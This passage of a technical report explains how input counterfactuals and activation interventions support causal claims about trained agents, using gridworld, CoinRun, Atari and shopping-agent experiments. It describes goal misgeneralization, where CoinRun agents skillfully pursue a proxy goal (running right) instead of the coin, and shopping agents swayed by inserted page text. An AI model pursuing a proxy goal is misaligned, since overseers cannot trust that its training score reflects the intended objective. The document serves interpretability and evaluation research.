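# Behavioral Counterfactuals and Activation Interventions as Causal Evidence About Agents

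## The two kinds of experiment and the claims they are asked to support

Researchers run two kinds of experiment on trained artificial agents to find out why the agents act as they do. In behavioral counterfactual experiments, they change what the agent encounters, for example by moving an object, closing a door, or rewording an instruction, and watch whether its behavior changes. In activation interventions, they keep the surroundings the same and change numbers inside the agent's neural network while it runs. Both apply a general principle of causal inference, that researchers can learn whether one thing causes another by changing the first and seeing what happens to the second. Artificial agents suit these experiments unusually well because a researcher can rerun a program from the same starting point as often as she likes, changing only one thing, which nobody can do with a person or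 an animal.

### Agents and networks

An agent is a system that turns observations into actions. At each time step it receives an observation from its environment, such as a picture of a maze, and returns an action, such as a step to the left. The action changes the environment, which then supplies the next observation. An episode is one run of this loop from a starting state to an end. Designers usually build such agents by reinforcement learning, in which they attach a numerical reward to the outcomes they want and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more reward. A language model that reads text, issues a command and reads the result follows the same loop, with text in place of pictures.

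The part that turns observations into actions, the policy, is nowadays mostly a neural network, hence the term policy network. The network consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and applies a simple function to every sum, often one that replaces negative results with zero (ReLU). A small network with two such layers computes, from an input $x$,

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 h_1), \qquad \text{scores} = W_3 h_2 .$$

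The $W$s are the weights. Training sets them, and they stay fixed afterwards. The numbers in $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the activations, which the network recomputes for every input. One computation from input to scores is called a forward pass. Each possible action gets one score, and the agent either takes the highest-scoring action or draws one at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely. In networks that process images, a layer's activations form a stack of grids called channels, and each grid roughly maps where some learned pattern occurs in the image.

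### Causal models and the do-operator

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. Each endogenous variable has an equation that determines its value, while exogenous variables get their values from outside the model. For example, suppose a keeper tosses a coin ($K$) each morning to choose the left or right arm of a T-shaped maze, then puts cheese ($C$) in that arm and lights a lamp ($L$) above it. Which way a mouse turns in the maze ($T$) depends on whether it is hungry ($H$). On four days in five, the mouse is hungry and goes to the cheese. On the other days, it has already eaten and takes the other arm.

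$$C = K, \qquad L = K, \qquad T = \begin{cases} C & \text{if hungry} \\ \text{the arm opposite } C & \text{if not} \end{cases}$$

Here $K$ and $H$ are exogenous. Fix them and everything else follows.

An intervention sets one variable by force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines it as overriding a variable's normal equation while leaving all the other equations unchanged. In the usual notation, the do-operator, $do(C = \text{right})$ means replacing $C = K$ with $C = \text{right}$. The lamp still follows the coin and the mouse still follows its own equation, so the change affects the turn but not the coin.

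According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an intervention can be any suitably independent causal process, whether or not a person is involved. In a randomized drug trial, a familiar example, a coin flip determines who takes the drug, so education and health insurance, which normally influence who takes it, no longer do.

### Association, intervention, counterfactual

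The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, each requiring stricter assumptions than the one below it (*Reasoning about Causality in Games*, 2023). The mouse example shows why the levels differ.

An observer who only keeps records can answer questions of association, such as how often the mouse turns left on days when the cheese is on the left. For this mouse, $P(T = \text{left} \mid C = \text{left}) = 0.8$. Suppose a second mouse ignores the cheese and follows the lamp, but also does the opposite one day in five. Because the lamp and cheese are always in the same arm, the same probability is 0.8 for this mouse too, and no number of such records would distinguish the two.

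Moving the cheese distinguishes the two agents. Under $do(C = \text{left})$ the cheese-follower still turns left with probability 0.8. The lamp hangs on the left only half the time, so the lamp-follower turns left with probability $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5$, and the cheese makes no difference to its choice. This is the level of intervention, where the question is what will happen, on days in general, if someone puts the cheese on the left.

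A counterfactual question looks back at one occasion. On Tuesday the cheese was on the left and the cheese-follower turned left. Would it have turned right had the cheese been on the right? *Deep Structural Causal Shape Models* (2022) lists the three steps that answer it. Abduction comes first: infer the exogenous values from what happened. The mouse went to the cheese, so on Tuesday it was hungry. Then action: set $C$ to right. Then prediction: solve the equations again with Tuesday's hunger in them. The mouse turns right, with certainty,

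$$P(T_{C=\text{right}} = \text{right} \mid C = \text{left},\, T = \text{left}) = 1,$$

where the subscript marks the turn the mouse would have made under that intervention. The forward-looking answer, $P(T = \text{right} \mid do(C = \text{right}))$, is only 0.8. The gap between the two is what Tuesday's behavior reveals about Tuesday's mouse.

A structural counterfactual supposes that the cheese moved and nothing before it changed, through what the philosopher David Lewis called a minor "miracle". This excludes backtracking, which would infer that if the cheese had been on the right, the coin must have fallen the other way, and so the lamp would have been on the right too. The lamp-follower would still have turned left if only the cheese had moved, but would have turned right if the coin had fallen differently. Experimenters with artificial agents choose between these readings whenever they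 decide whether to move one object in a scene or to generate a new scene in which that object lies elsewhere.

### Why an artificial agent can be rerun

The keeper never observes both turns, because by Wednesday the mouse is hungry in a different way and remembers Tuesday. The last calculation was certain only because of its equations, and for a live animal those equations are guesses.

With a program the guesswork mostly goes away. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, write the loop between agent and environment as four functions:

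$$w_t = W(w_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \omega), \quad o_t = O(w_t, \omega), \quad m_t = M(m_{t-1}, o_t, \omega), \quad a_t = A(m_t, \omega).$$

The state of the world is $w$, the observation is $o$, the agent's memory is $m$ and the action is $a$. The random seed $\omega$ is the number from which a program generates all its apparent randomness, so fixing the seed makes the program deterministic. A simulator can record an episode, rewind it to any step, change the seed, a state, an observation or an action, and continue the loop from there as a new branch. The original and the branch share the same history up to the change.

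The analyst then needs little abduction, since she can read off the exogenous values that she would have to infer for a mouse. For a single decision, one more forward pass with an edited observation gives the counterfactual scores, because the scores are a fixed function of the weights, the memory and the observation. The seed matters only if the agent draws its action at random.

Déletang and colleagues call counterfactuals obtained this way "empirically grounded". They note that an analyst cannot obtain them when there is no realistic simulator, as for an agent acting in the real world, or when she has only limited use of one, as with proprietary systems. She must then reason from a population of similar agents, as the mouse's keeper does. Without a suitable population, they argue, she cannot hope to make meaningful counterfactual claims about the agent at all. Even a perfect rerun shows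 only what this agent would have done at this step, from this state and with this seed. Whether the same holds across mazes is a statistical question that takes many reruns over many mazes to answer.

### Where each experiment acts

The steps from surroundings to behavior form a chain, and the two kinds of experiment enter it at different links.

```
environment --> observation --> activations --> action --> environment
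     ^               ^               ^                     (next step)
     |               |               |
input           input           activation
intervention    intervention    intervention
(whole episode) (one step)
```

An input intervention changes the agent's observation or environment without changing the network. A behavioral counterfactual is what the agent would have done under such a change. An activation intervention changes activations during a run without changing the input. Let $h = f(o)$ be the activations at some layer and $a = g(h)$ the action that the rest of the network computes from them. An input intervention replaces $o$ with $o'$ and yields $g(f(o'))$. An activation intervention replaces $h$ with $h'$ and yields $g(h')$, whatever the observation was. Usually the experimenter replaces only part of $h$, such as one channel, and the rest keeps its values from $o$.

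Changing a network's input and changing its activations are formally the same operation on different variables. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) treats a neural network as a causal model in which every activation is a variable and the weights define the equations, so giving the network an input is itself an intervention on the input variables. The paper also notes that an experimenter can measure and set every variable in a network exactly, unlike in the study of weather, brains or economies.

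Moving the cheese in the picture changes every activation that responds to the picture, so if the action changes, we know that something inside the network responded to the cheese, but not what. Setting a channel by hand shows that the channel can change the action, but by itself it does not show what in the world normally changes the channel. It also cuts the link between the observation and the altered activations, so it can put the network into a state that no observation would produce. Researchers still disagree about how much weight to give results from such states.

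Input interventions differ in how long they last. Suppose an agent stands at a junction with the cheese to its left, and the experimenter edits one observation so that the cheese appears on the right. The agent steps right. The next observation is unedited and shows the cheese on the left again, so the agent turns around and fetches it. The edit reversed the agent's decision at the junction but did not change whether it reached the cheese. If the experimenter had moved the cheese in the environment itself, every later observation would have shown it on the right, and the agent would have ended up in the right arm.

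Small effects can also accumulate over an episode. Lowering the chance of a correct turn from 0.9 to 0.8 at each of ten junctions cuts the chance of getting all of them right from about 35 percent to about 11 percent. If the agent has a memory, a single edited observation can keep affecting behavior after the observations return to normal, because the edit has already changed $m$. An experimenter can likewise alter activations for one forward pass or at every step. So a report of either kind of experiment has to state what the researcher changed, for how long, and which behavior they measured.

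### Four claims of rising strength

Researchers use these experiments to support conclusions that differ a good deal in how much they assert. Four of them cover most cases.

1. The dependence claim: the agent's behavior depends on feature F.
2. The carrier claim: a particular variable inside the network carries that dependence.
3. The procedure claim: the network decides by a stated procedure.
4. The goal claim: the agent has goal G.

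The dependence claim requires little evidence. If the mouse turns left when the cheese is on the left, and turns right after someone moves only the cheese, then its turn depends on where the cheese is, at least in that maze. One pair of runs can establish this. No number of runs in which the mouse's behavior stays the same can quite refute the claim, because the cheese may matter in an untested maze. Identifying the relevant feature also takes judgment. Moving the cheese moves a patch of yellow, changes which corner has an object near it, and changes the length of the route, and the experimenter has to show which of these made the difference.

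To test the carrier claim, that a particular part of the network carries the agent's dependence on the cheese's position, the experimenter has to intervene on activations inside the network. Suppose a channel takes one value when the cheese is on the left and another when it is on the right. If the channel carries the dependence, setting it to its "right" value while the image still shows the cheese on the left should make the agent go right. Holding it at its "left" value when the cheese moves to the right should keep the agent going left. If only the first test succeeds, other parts of the network may also carry the information.

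The procedure claim describes the steps between observation and action in terms a person can follow. For example, an agent might find the side the cheese is on and turn that way, or it might work out the length of the route to the cheese through each arm and take the shorter one. In a plain T-maze, both procedures produce the same turns on every input, so behavior in that maze cannot distinguish them. They respond differently when an experimenter changes the value for the length of the left-hand route, because only the second procedure contains that value. Geiger and colleagues observe that in one sense researchers already know every causal fact about a network, since they have all its weights and can compute all its activations. Researchers lack a simpler account that is still true to those facts, and causal abstraction is a theory of when such an account is true to them.

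The goal claim, that the mouse is seeking the cheese, implies predictions about what it will do in mazes nobody has built yet. For example, it will look for another way if the left arm is blocked, or search if the cheese is out of sight. A mouse that had only learned to walk toward yellow patches would behave the same as a cheese-seeking mouse in every maze it knew. The goal claim therefore goes further beyond the evidence than the other claims, whichever experiment supplied it.

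"Rising strength" refers to how much each claim rules out, but a stronger claim does not always imply the weaker ones. People attribute goals to one another without knowing the procedure in anyone's head, and an engineer could know a network's full procedure at one junction without knowing what the agent would pursue in a different building. A result that supports one claim may therefore have no bearing on the claims ranked just above and below it. The rest of this report is about which experiment supports which claim, and how far. The most frequent example is a network trained to find cheese in mazes, which researchers have examined with both kinds of experiment.

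## Changing the agent's surroundings and watching what it does

Input interventions require only an agent and an environment that the experimenter can edit, not access to the inside of the network. The hard part is choosing the edit. A trained agent usually does well in the mazes or games it learned on, but several different habits would earn the same score there, so the experimenter has to build a situation in which those habits lead to different actions.

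### The procedure

Most such studies go through the same steps, whether or not they list them.

1. Name the suspected cause and the behavior it is supposed to influence, for example "the side the pill is on determines which way the agent turns".
2. Find what the suspected cause is confounded with, meaning whatever else varied along with it in training and in ordinary play.
3. Change the suspected cause independently of those other things.
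4. Hold the rest fixed, usually by running the same level with the same random seed, with and without the change.
5. Choose an outcome measure, such as the end of the maze the agent reaches, before seeing the results.
6. Rerun many times, over many levels and seeds.
7. Estimate how much the outcome changed, and how uncertain the estimate is.

Finding the confounders takes the most ingenuity. Déletang and colleagues work through six small cases in gridworlds, where an agent moves one square at a time in four directions. The analyst does not know how the agents were trained. In each case, the analyst first probes the agent in test environments, then writes down a causal model to test. Déletang and colleagues call this work labor-intensive and do not know how to automate it.

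### The grass-sand maze

In the grass-sand maze, a T-shaped corridor has a reward pill at the end of one arm, and the episode finishes when the agent reaches either end. The floor is grass or sand. The researchers trained agent A only on mazes where the floor type always went with the same side for the pill, and agent B on all four combinations. (Their description pairs sand with left, but their results fit only the opposite pairing, grass with left.)

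Let $R$ be the side the pill is on, $F$ the floor, and $T$ the end the agent reaches. An unobserved variable $C$ sets both $R$ and $F$, and the agent's choice may depend on either of them. Let $q_g$ and $q_s$ be the chances that the agent turns left when the pill is on the left and the floor is grass ($g$) or sand ($s$). For someone who only watches, the chance of a left turn when the pill is on the left is

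$$P(T=l \mid R=l) = q_g\,P(F=g \mid R=l) + q_s\,P(F=s \mid R=l).$$

In the ordinary mazes, a pill on the left always comes with grass, so only the first term remains. Both agents reach the left end with probability 0.996.

Now the analyst puts the pill on the left by hand. This cuts the link from $C$ to $R$ and leaves two things unchanged. The floor still follows $C$, so grass and sand keep their overall frequencies, $P(F=f \mid do(R=l)) = P(F=f)$. The agent also responds to a given floor and pill in the same way however they got there. Substituting both facts gives the adjustment formula:

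$$P(T=l \mid do(R=l)) = q_g\,P(F=g) + q_s\,P(F=s).$$

Only the weights on the floors differ between the two expressions.

Agent A goes left with probability 0.996 on grass and 0.013 on sand. If it ignores the pill and the two floors are equally common, the formula gives a probability of going left of $0.5 \times 0.996 + 0.5 \times 0.013 \approx 0.505$. Déletang and colleagues estimated 0.536 with the pill on the left and 0.527 with it on the right, so moving the pill from right to left raised the probability by about one percentage point. Both estimates are slightly above one half, as they would be if grass had come up slightly more often than sand in the sample. Agent B went to the pill's side with probability 0.996 wherever the analyst put it. When the analyst forced the floor to be grass, agent A went left with probability 0.996 and agent B with probability 0.515.

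The formula includes the probability that the agent goes left when the floor is sand and the pill is on the left. Watching the agent in the ordinary mazes can't reveal this probability, because that combination never occurs there. Statisticians often apply the adjustment formula to records alone, which works when every combination occurs at least occasionally. In these mazes the floor type and the pill's side were perfectly correlated, so the researchers had to create the missing combinations by switching the pill's side at random.

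They estimated the probabilities from 1000 runs, starting from a flat prior, which assumes that all probabilities are equally likely. With this prior, $k$ successes in $n$ tries give an estimate of $(k+1)/(n+2)$, so 250 successes in 250 tries give $251/252 = 0.996$. This figure recurs throughout their results and probably means that the agent never failed in a group of about 250 runs. They did not compute confidence intervals, but they recommend that anyone assessing risk do so. An estimate near one half from 1000 runs has a standard error of about 0.016.

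### Where the agent keeps a cue

The floor-memory maze tests how an agent carries information over time. A grass or sand tile at the start of a wide corridor indicates whether the reward is at the left or the right end. The agent sees only one square in each direction, so it can no longer see the tile when it has to turn. It can remember the cue internally, or it can walk along the left wall after grass and the right wall after sand, then turn toward that wall at the end. In the second case, its position stores the cue.

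One agent had a memory layer, which passes numbers from each step to the next, and the other had none. Without interference, both reached the correct end after a grass cue almost every time (0.996 and 0.990). The analyst then pushed each agent to the opposite wall after it had seen the cue and walked three steps. The agent with memory still reached the correct end with probability 0.996, but the agent without memory did so with probability 0.107 after a grass cue and 0.004 after a sand cue.

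The push changes the agent's position, a variable that lies between the cue and the choice. Setting the position by hand removes the cue's influence on the turn if the cue acts only through position, but some influence remains if it also acts through internal memory. The second agent could not store anything in internal memory, so the researchers knew the right answer in advance, and the case also served as a check on the method. An unfamiliar agent might store the cue in both its position and its memory, and a push would then give an intermediate result.

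### Four more designs

In the pick-up environment, an agent has to collect a single reward placed somewhere in a room. Agents A and B both trained with random starting positions, but agent B saw rewards only in the southern quarter of the room. When tested on rewards in the south, agents A and B succeeded with probability 0.988 and 0.965 respectively. The analyst then moved the reward around the room. Agent A stayed at about 0.99 everywhere, while agent B reached 0.986 in the south, 0.711 in the west, 0.507 in the east and 0.230 in the north. If all four quarters were equally common, agent B's average would be about 0.61, which would hide how much its success varies. Estimating success separately for each part of the range shows where the agent fails.

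In the gated-room case, the analyst cannot rerun the agent. The analyst has seen it once, taking a red pill when one of two gates was open, and wants to know which pill it would have taken had the other gate been open. Each room holds a red and a green pill. The researchers trained one agent to collect red pills and another to collect green ones, and assumed that the unknown agent was equally likely to be of either type. Given the single observation, the probability that it is a red-collector is 0.996. A red-collector takes the red pill with about the same probability, so the counterfactual probability is $0.996 \times 0.996 + 0.004 \times 0.004 \approx 0.992$. This calculation assumes that the agent is one of the two types. If it had taken the red pill only because that pill was nearest, the calculation would still have given 0.992.

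In the mimic environment, a blue and a red agent stand in a corridor and step left or right at the same moment. One chooses at random and the other copies it, with a 10 percent rate of random actions. Because they step simultaneously, the analyst cannot tell from a record of their steps which one leads. The analyst therefore forces the red agent to step left and watches the blue one. If blue leads, it steps left half the time. If blue copies, it steps left about nine times in ten. Starting from even odds, a left step by blue lowers the probability that it leads to $0.5/(0.5+0.9) \approx 0.36$, and a right step raises it to $0.5/(0.5+0.1) \approx 0.83$. The estimates from simulation were 0.361 and 0.823. A single left step by blue is weak evidence because it multiplies the odds that blue is the imitator by only 1.8, but left steps in five such trials would raise those odds to about 19 to 1.

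The key-door environment concerns the route by which a cause takes effect. A reward lies behind a door that is sometimes closed, and a key opens it. Agent A always fetches the key when the door is closed (0.998) and about half the time when it is open (0.513). Agent B, trained only with closed doors, nearly always fetches it (0.998 and 0.996). To measure how much the door matters by way of the key, the researchers chained two interventions together:

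$$f(D=d) = \sum_{k} P(R=1 \mid do(K=k))\,P(K=k \mid do(D=d)),$$

where $D$ is the state of the door, $K$ is whether the agent takes the key, and $R=1$ means that it gets the reward. When the analyst made agent A take the key, it got the reward with probability 0.979, and when the analyst prevented it, with probability 0.497. For an open door the formula therefore gives $0.979 \times 0.513 + 0.497 \times 0.487 \approx 0.744$, against 0.978 for a closed one. The difference is 0.234 for agent A and 0.001 for agent B, so only agent A's key-fetching depends on the door.

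The figure 0.744 measures one pathway in isolation and does not predict how often the agent succeeds. The formula combines how often the agent fetches the key when the door is open with the value of the key averaged over open and closed doors. When the door is open, agent A actually gets the reward with probability 0.995, because it does not need the key.

### Moving the coin in CoinRun

The best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), uses CoinRun, a platform game whose levels are generated by a program. The agent starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. The researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and then put it in random places. The agents still ran to the right-hand end, skillfully avoiding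 the hazards, and generally ignored the coin. The researchers called this goal misgeneralization because the agents had kept their skills but used them to pursue something other than what training had rewarded.

Moving the coin separates "get the coin" from "go right", but an agent with the goal "go right" would still behave the same as one with the goal "go to the wall". To separate these two goals, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent walked through it and kept going all 114 times it reached the wall, which puts the 95 percent upper bound on the true rate of stopping at about 2.6 percent. The network also contains a critic, a second output that estimates future reward and guides training. The critic gave its highest values when the agent stood at the wall, so the network's two outputs depended on different features of the level.

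Researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way. Color mattered more than shape, although nothing in training favored either. Putting two cues that coincided in training into conflict shows which one influences the choice more, but it doesn't show that the other has no influence.

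Counting how often the agent gets the coin is less informative than it seems, because an agent that runs right will often bump into a coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore computed how often an agent would collect a coin that was invisible to it. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on correcting the fault, a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The paper plausibly attributes the difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. Langosco and colleagues also distinguished dying or getting stuck from reaching the end without the coin, two kinds of failure that a single success rate would combine.

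Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define which levels can be informative at all. Let $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ be the reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect in level $\theta$ under the intended goal $R$, and $V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)$ the same for a proxy goal $\tilde R$, such as "go to the corner" in place of "go to the cheese". The level is non-distinguishing if

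$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

that is, if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. A maze with the cheese in the corner is such a level, and a thousand successes there are no evidence about which goal the agent pursues.

The same definition explains why a high training score gives little assurance that an agent has learned the intended goal. Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of the training levels distinguishes the intended goal from the proxy, and that returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on each of these levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If training can stop at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it can stop at the proxy-pursuing policy. This shows that the outcome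 is possible, but not how often it happens. In practice, a few distinguishing levels can be enough to change what the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in only 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the agents' behavior. A separate replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of a level went on to collect coins placed anywhere. Whether behavior can ever single out one goal is a harder problem, which this report returns to after the evidence from inside the network.

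### Natural or artificial test inputs

An experimenter can test an agent in situations that could arise in play or in ones that never could. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee et al., 2018) sorts a game's states into on-policy states, which the agent reaches by its own play; off-policy states, which some other player could reach; and unreachable states, which exist only if someone edits the game. An experimenter can put the agent in off-policy states by forcing a few random actions or by starting it in the middle of a game played by a person or another agent. Creating unreachable states requires a simulator that allows edits.

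One example comes from Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which a player earns points by walking along the segments of a grid for the first time. Researchers marked a single segment as already walked at the start. This left the agent, if anything, closer to finishing the level, but it collected about a tenth of its usual reward. The edit changes one thing and leaves the rules alone, whereas an off-policy state, such as one taken from another player's game, usually differs from the agent's own states in many ways at once. However, no sequence of moves produces the edited starting position, so one might object that the agent never needed to cope with it.

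Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, distinguish editing the picture an agent sees from editing the game itself. Many researchers explain game-playing agents with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to the network's output. They often make these maps by blurring or masking part of the picture, but a blurred patch doesn't correspond to any state of the game. If the experimenter instead moves an object in the game's memory, the game redraws the screen, so every picture the agent receives still depicts some state. In a survey of 11 papers, Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps, only three of which had more direct experimental support. They also tested agents playing Breakout by moving the gap in the bricks sideways, and the bright region of the saliency map did not reliably follow. That bright region was the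 basis for a popular belief that agents learn to aim the ball at the gap.

Most ways of making a test unfamiliar also make it harder, so a lower score might only mean that the task was too difficult. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, avoid this problem by making games easier. They built more than 224 variations of 33 Atari games by altering the games' working memory. In one variation of Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, the cars stand still. In Pong, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, so its height is a good clue to the ball's height. In the "lazy enemy" variation, the opponent stays still while the ball flies toward the agent, and agents that had learned to use the opponent as a clue play worse.

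About 130 people learned one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes and then played a variation of it. Their scores rose in 13 games, fell slightly in one and fell notably in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze layout had changed. The trained networks mostly lost much of their score, and even the most robust deep-learning algorithm, IMPALA, lost more than half in 10 of the 15 games. Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents rely on shortcuts throughout. The human comparison rules out extra difficulty as the explanation, but the networks may simply have failed on pictures unlike those they trained on, without having relied on any particular shortcut. The Pong test is more convincing than most of the others because it removes one specific clue and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged.

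### One feature or several

Changing one feature at a time gives clean comparisons, but each result holds only for the values the other features had during the test. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can matter for language-model shopping agents. The researchers built software that edits web pages before they reach the agent. The agent sees two products in separate browser tabs and has to put one in the cart. The researchers varied the order of the tabs, added phrases such as "This product is a best seller!" to one product, the other or neither, and in some trials set ratings and prices equal. They ran more than 80,000 trials on 17 models.

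When ratings were left as they were, being cheaper raised a product's chance of being chosen by about 30 percentage points for Llama 4 Maverick and about 25 for GPT-5. When ratings were equal, the effects were 93 and about 76 points. An experimenter who tested price in only one condition would have found either a weak influence or an almost decisive one, and either finding would have been correct for that condition. Varying the order of the products also mattered, because GPT-4.1 Nano chose whichever product it saw first, with an effect of about 90 points, and hardly reacted to rating, price or phrasing. If the cheaper product had always been in the first tab, this model would have looked extremely price-conscious. Thirty human participants who chose between the same products showed effects of 10 points or less for every feature.

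An experiment can vary many features at once and still separate their effects if each feature varies independently. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) used pages with eight products and 500 scenarios per product category. For each scenario, the experimenters shuffled the products' positions, assigned labels such as "Sponsored" at random, and randomly shifted prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. Because nothing about a product determines its position or label, comparing scenarios isolates the effect of each. They chose shifts large enough to affect the agent's choice but small enough to keep the products within the ordinary range. Such designs need a lot of data. Ten features with two settings each have 1024 combinations, and estimating how features modify one another's effects takes far more trials than estimating their average effects.

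### One decision or a whole episode

In Amidar, the current score appears on the screen but doesn't affect the game. Saliency maps for an agent trained on Amidar highlighted the score, so Atrey and colleagues tested whether it mattered to the agent by editing the displayed number throughout the episode. They reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3000. They measured the reward collected over the first 1000 steps, averaged over 50 runs. The agent collected less reward under the edits, usually because it died early, and the drop was clear when the number jumped around. The saliency maps looked almost the same under all the edits, even though the agent's play varied.

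Measuring whole episodes shows whether the change makes a difference in the end, which is what a user of the agent would want to know, but it is a poor way to find out what caused any single action. After the first altered move, the agent is in a position it would not otherwise have reached, so later differences come partly from the edited score and partly from the new position. To isolate the score's direct influence, an experimenter can take frames from unedited play, change only the displayed score, and compare the network's action scores for each frame with and without the change. Agents with memory complicate both designs, and Atrey and colleagues warn that their own method would not work well for repeated interventions on such agents.

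The outcome measure can also hide important differences. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), who argue in *Position* that agents need behavioral tests as well as performance scores, cite a finding from simulated robot control. A controller that can only switch its motors fully on or off earns as much reward on standard tests as conventional controllers, but its jerky movements could damage a real machine. An experimenter who recorded only the reward would conclude that they behave alike.

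### How these experiments go wrong

The most common mistake is to change two things at once. Atrey and colleagues use the term "fat-hand" intervention, from the causal inference literature, for a manipulation that is meant to alter one factor but also alters others that matter. For example, moving a player to test how the agent responds to the player's location also changes the player's distance from every enemy. Moving the coin in CoinRun leaves a bare wall at the end of the level, which the agent never saw in training. As a control, the experimenter can make the same incidental change without the suspected cause, for example by removing the coin altogether, and check whether the behavior changes anyway.

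Some edits produce states where the question has no clear answer. Witty and colleagues count a state as a fair test only if the game's rules define what happens next, and they would not expect any agent to do well on random pixels. Even a well-defined state can be too strange to support a conclusion about ordinary play. If an agent wanders aimlessly in a maze with two pieces of cheese, its behavior may be weak evidence of how it handles one. Experimenters can guard against this by repeating the test with milder edits and checking whether the effect grows steadily with the size of the change or appears only at the extreme.

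A subtler error comes from regression, which fits an outcome to several measured features at once. A researcher runs an agent through thousands of randomly generated mazes, measures the length of the route to the cheese in each, and finds that success falls as the route gets longer. The program randomized whole mazes, so route length did not vary independently of their other features. Larger mazes have longer routes and also more junctions where the agent can go wrong, and the slope for route length mixes these influences. Adding the number of junctions to the regression removes the problem only if the researcher has thought of every such feature and modeled its influence correctly. The maze network examined later has behavioral statistics of this kind.

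Atrey and colleagues tested whether enemies near the player in Amidar stood out more in the heat maps. Across 1000 frames of ordinary play, distance clearly correlated with salience for two of the five enemies, but in opposite directions. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or farther, none of the five showed a detectable effect. The estimates from the intervention were noisy, so a small effect remains possible, but the significant correlations from ordinary play did not predict the effect of moving the enemies.

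The shopping experiments include a fix for this problem. Price differences in the original product pairs came from the catalog, and cheaper products may differ from expensive ones in many other ways that an agent can read off the page. So the researchers kept the same pairs and set the displayed prices equal. The preference for the product that had been cheaper largely disappeared, which means the agents had been responding to the price itself and not to something else that goes along with low prices.

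### Which features matter, and how the choice comes about

When the design avoids these errors, an input intervention directly supports the claim that the agent's choice depends on the floor, the opponent's paddle, or the price, and the experimenter can say by how much. The claim covers only the range of inputs tested. For example, Agent B in the pick-up room would have passed any test confined to the southern quarter. An agent that fails to respond to a change may lack the ability to respond rather than the inclination, a distinction that is especially important with language models.

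Behavioral tests can also narrow down the procedure an agent follows, as long as the candidate procedures would produce different behavior on some input the experimenter can create. A Pong network might copy the height of the opponent's paddle, or it might use that height to estimate where the ball is and then predict where it will land. The lazy enemy disrupts both procedures. Putting the paddle at various fixed distances from the ball could distinguish them, since a copying network would miss by a matching distance.

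The tests do not locate anything inside the network. The pathway that Déletang and colleagues traced from door to key to reward consists of events in the room. Their models have variables for the floor, the pill and the agent's position, but none for any layer or channel. Some part of agent A's network must make its behavior depend on the floor, but 1000 runs with a movable pill do not show which part, or whether several are involved.

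## Changing the agent's internal activations

An experimenter needs a network's weights to change its activations, along with software that can overwrite values partway through a forward pass. This limits the method to a network's developers and people who study networks with public weights.

### From a candidate site to a measured change

Suppose a policy network has learned to fetch cheese in T-mazes, and an experimenter wants to know what in the network makes the agent turn toward the cheese. She first looks for a site, meaning the layer, channel or direction where she will make her change. She can plot every channel over many mazes and look for one whose values are high wherever the cheese is. She can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some variable, such as the side the cheese is on, from a layer's activations.

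Next she states what information she thinks the site carries, precisely enough to predict an action. For example, she might say that high values on the left of this channel mean the cheese is on the left, so raising them will make the agent turn left. A claim like "this channel matters for navigation" is too vague, because any edit that damaged the network would seem to confirm it.

She then chooses an edit and its controls. A random change of the same size at the same site shows how much any disturbance there affects the agent. The same change in an unrelated channel shows whether the effect is specific to the site. Replacing the activations with an exact copy of themselves should change nothing, so this control catches software errors.

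In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide written for language models, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend measuring the difference between the scores of two competing answers rather than the probability of one of them. With two actions, an edit that adds 2 to the score difference raises the probability of a left turn from 0.27 to 0.73 if the difference was $-1$, but only from 0.95 to 0.99 if it was 3, so the probabilities make the same effect look very different. The score difference can also mislead. If the agent was strongly inclined to turn the wrong way, an edit that merely damages the network will bring the two scores closer together, which looks like a step toward the correct turn. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each score separately.

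Finally, she repeats the edit at several strengths, as she would with an edit to the surroundings, and gives little weight to an effect that appears only at extreme strengths.

### The edits

Let $S$ be the site and $h_S(o)$ its activations on observation $o$. The base run is the run that the experimenter alters. Everything outside $S$ keeps its value from the base run, except where the change affects later layers.

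**Setting a value.** The experimenter overwrites the site with a value she has chosen:

$$h_S \leftarrow v.$$

This tests whether the action follows the value. The highest value that the site reached on some set of ordinary inputs is a safer choice of $v$ than an arbitrary large number.

**Ablation.** She wipes out what the site holds, either with zeros or with the site's average over many inputs:

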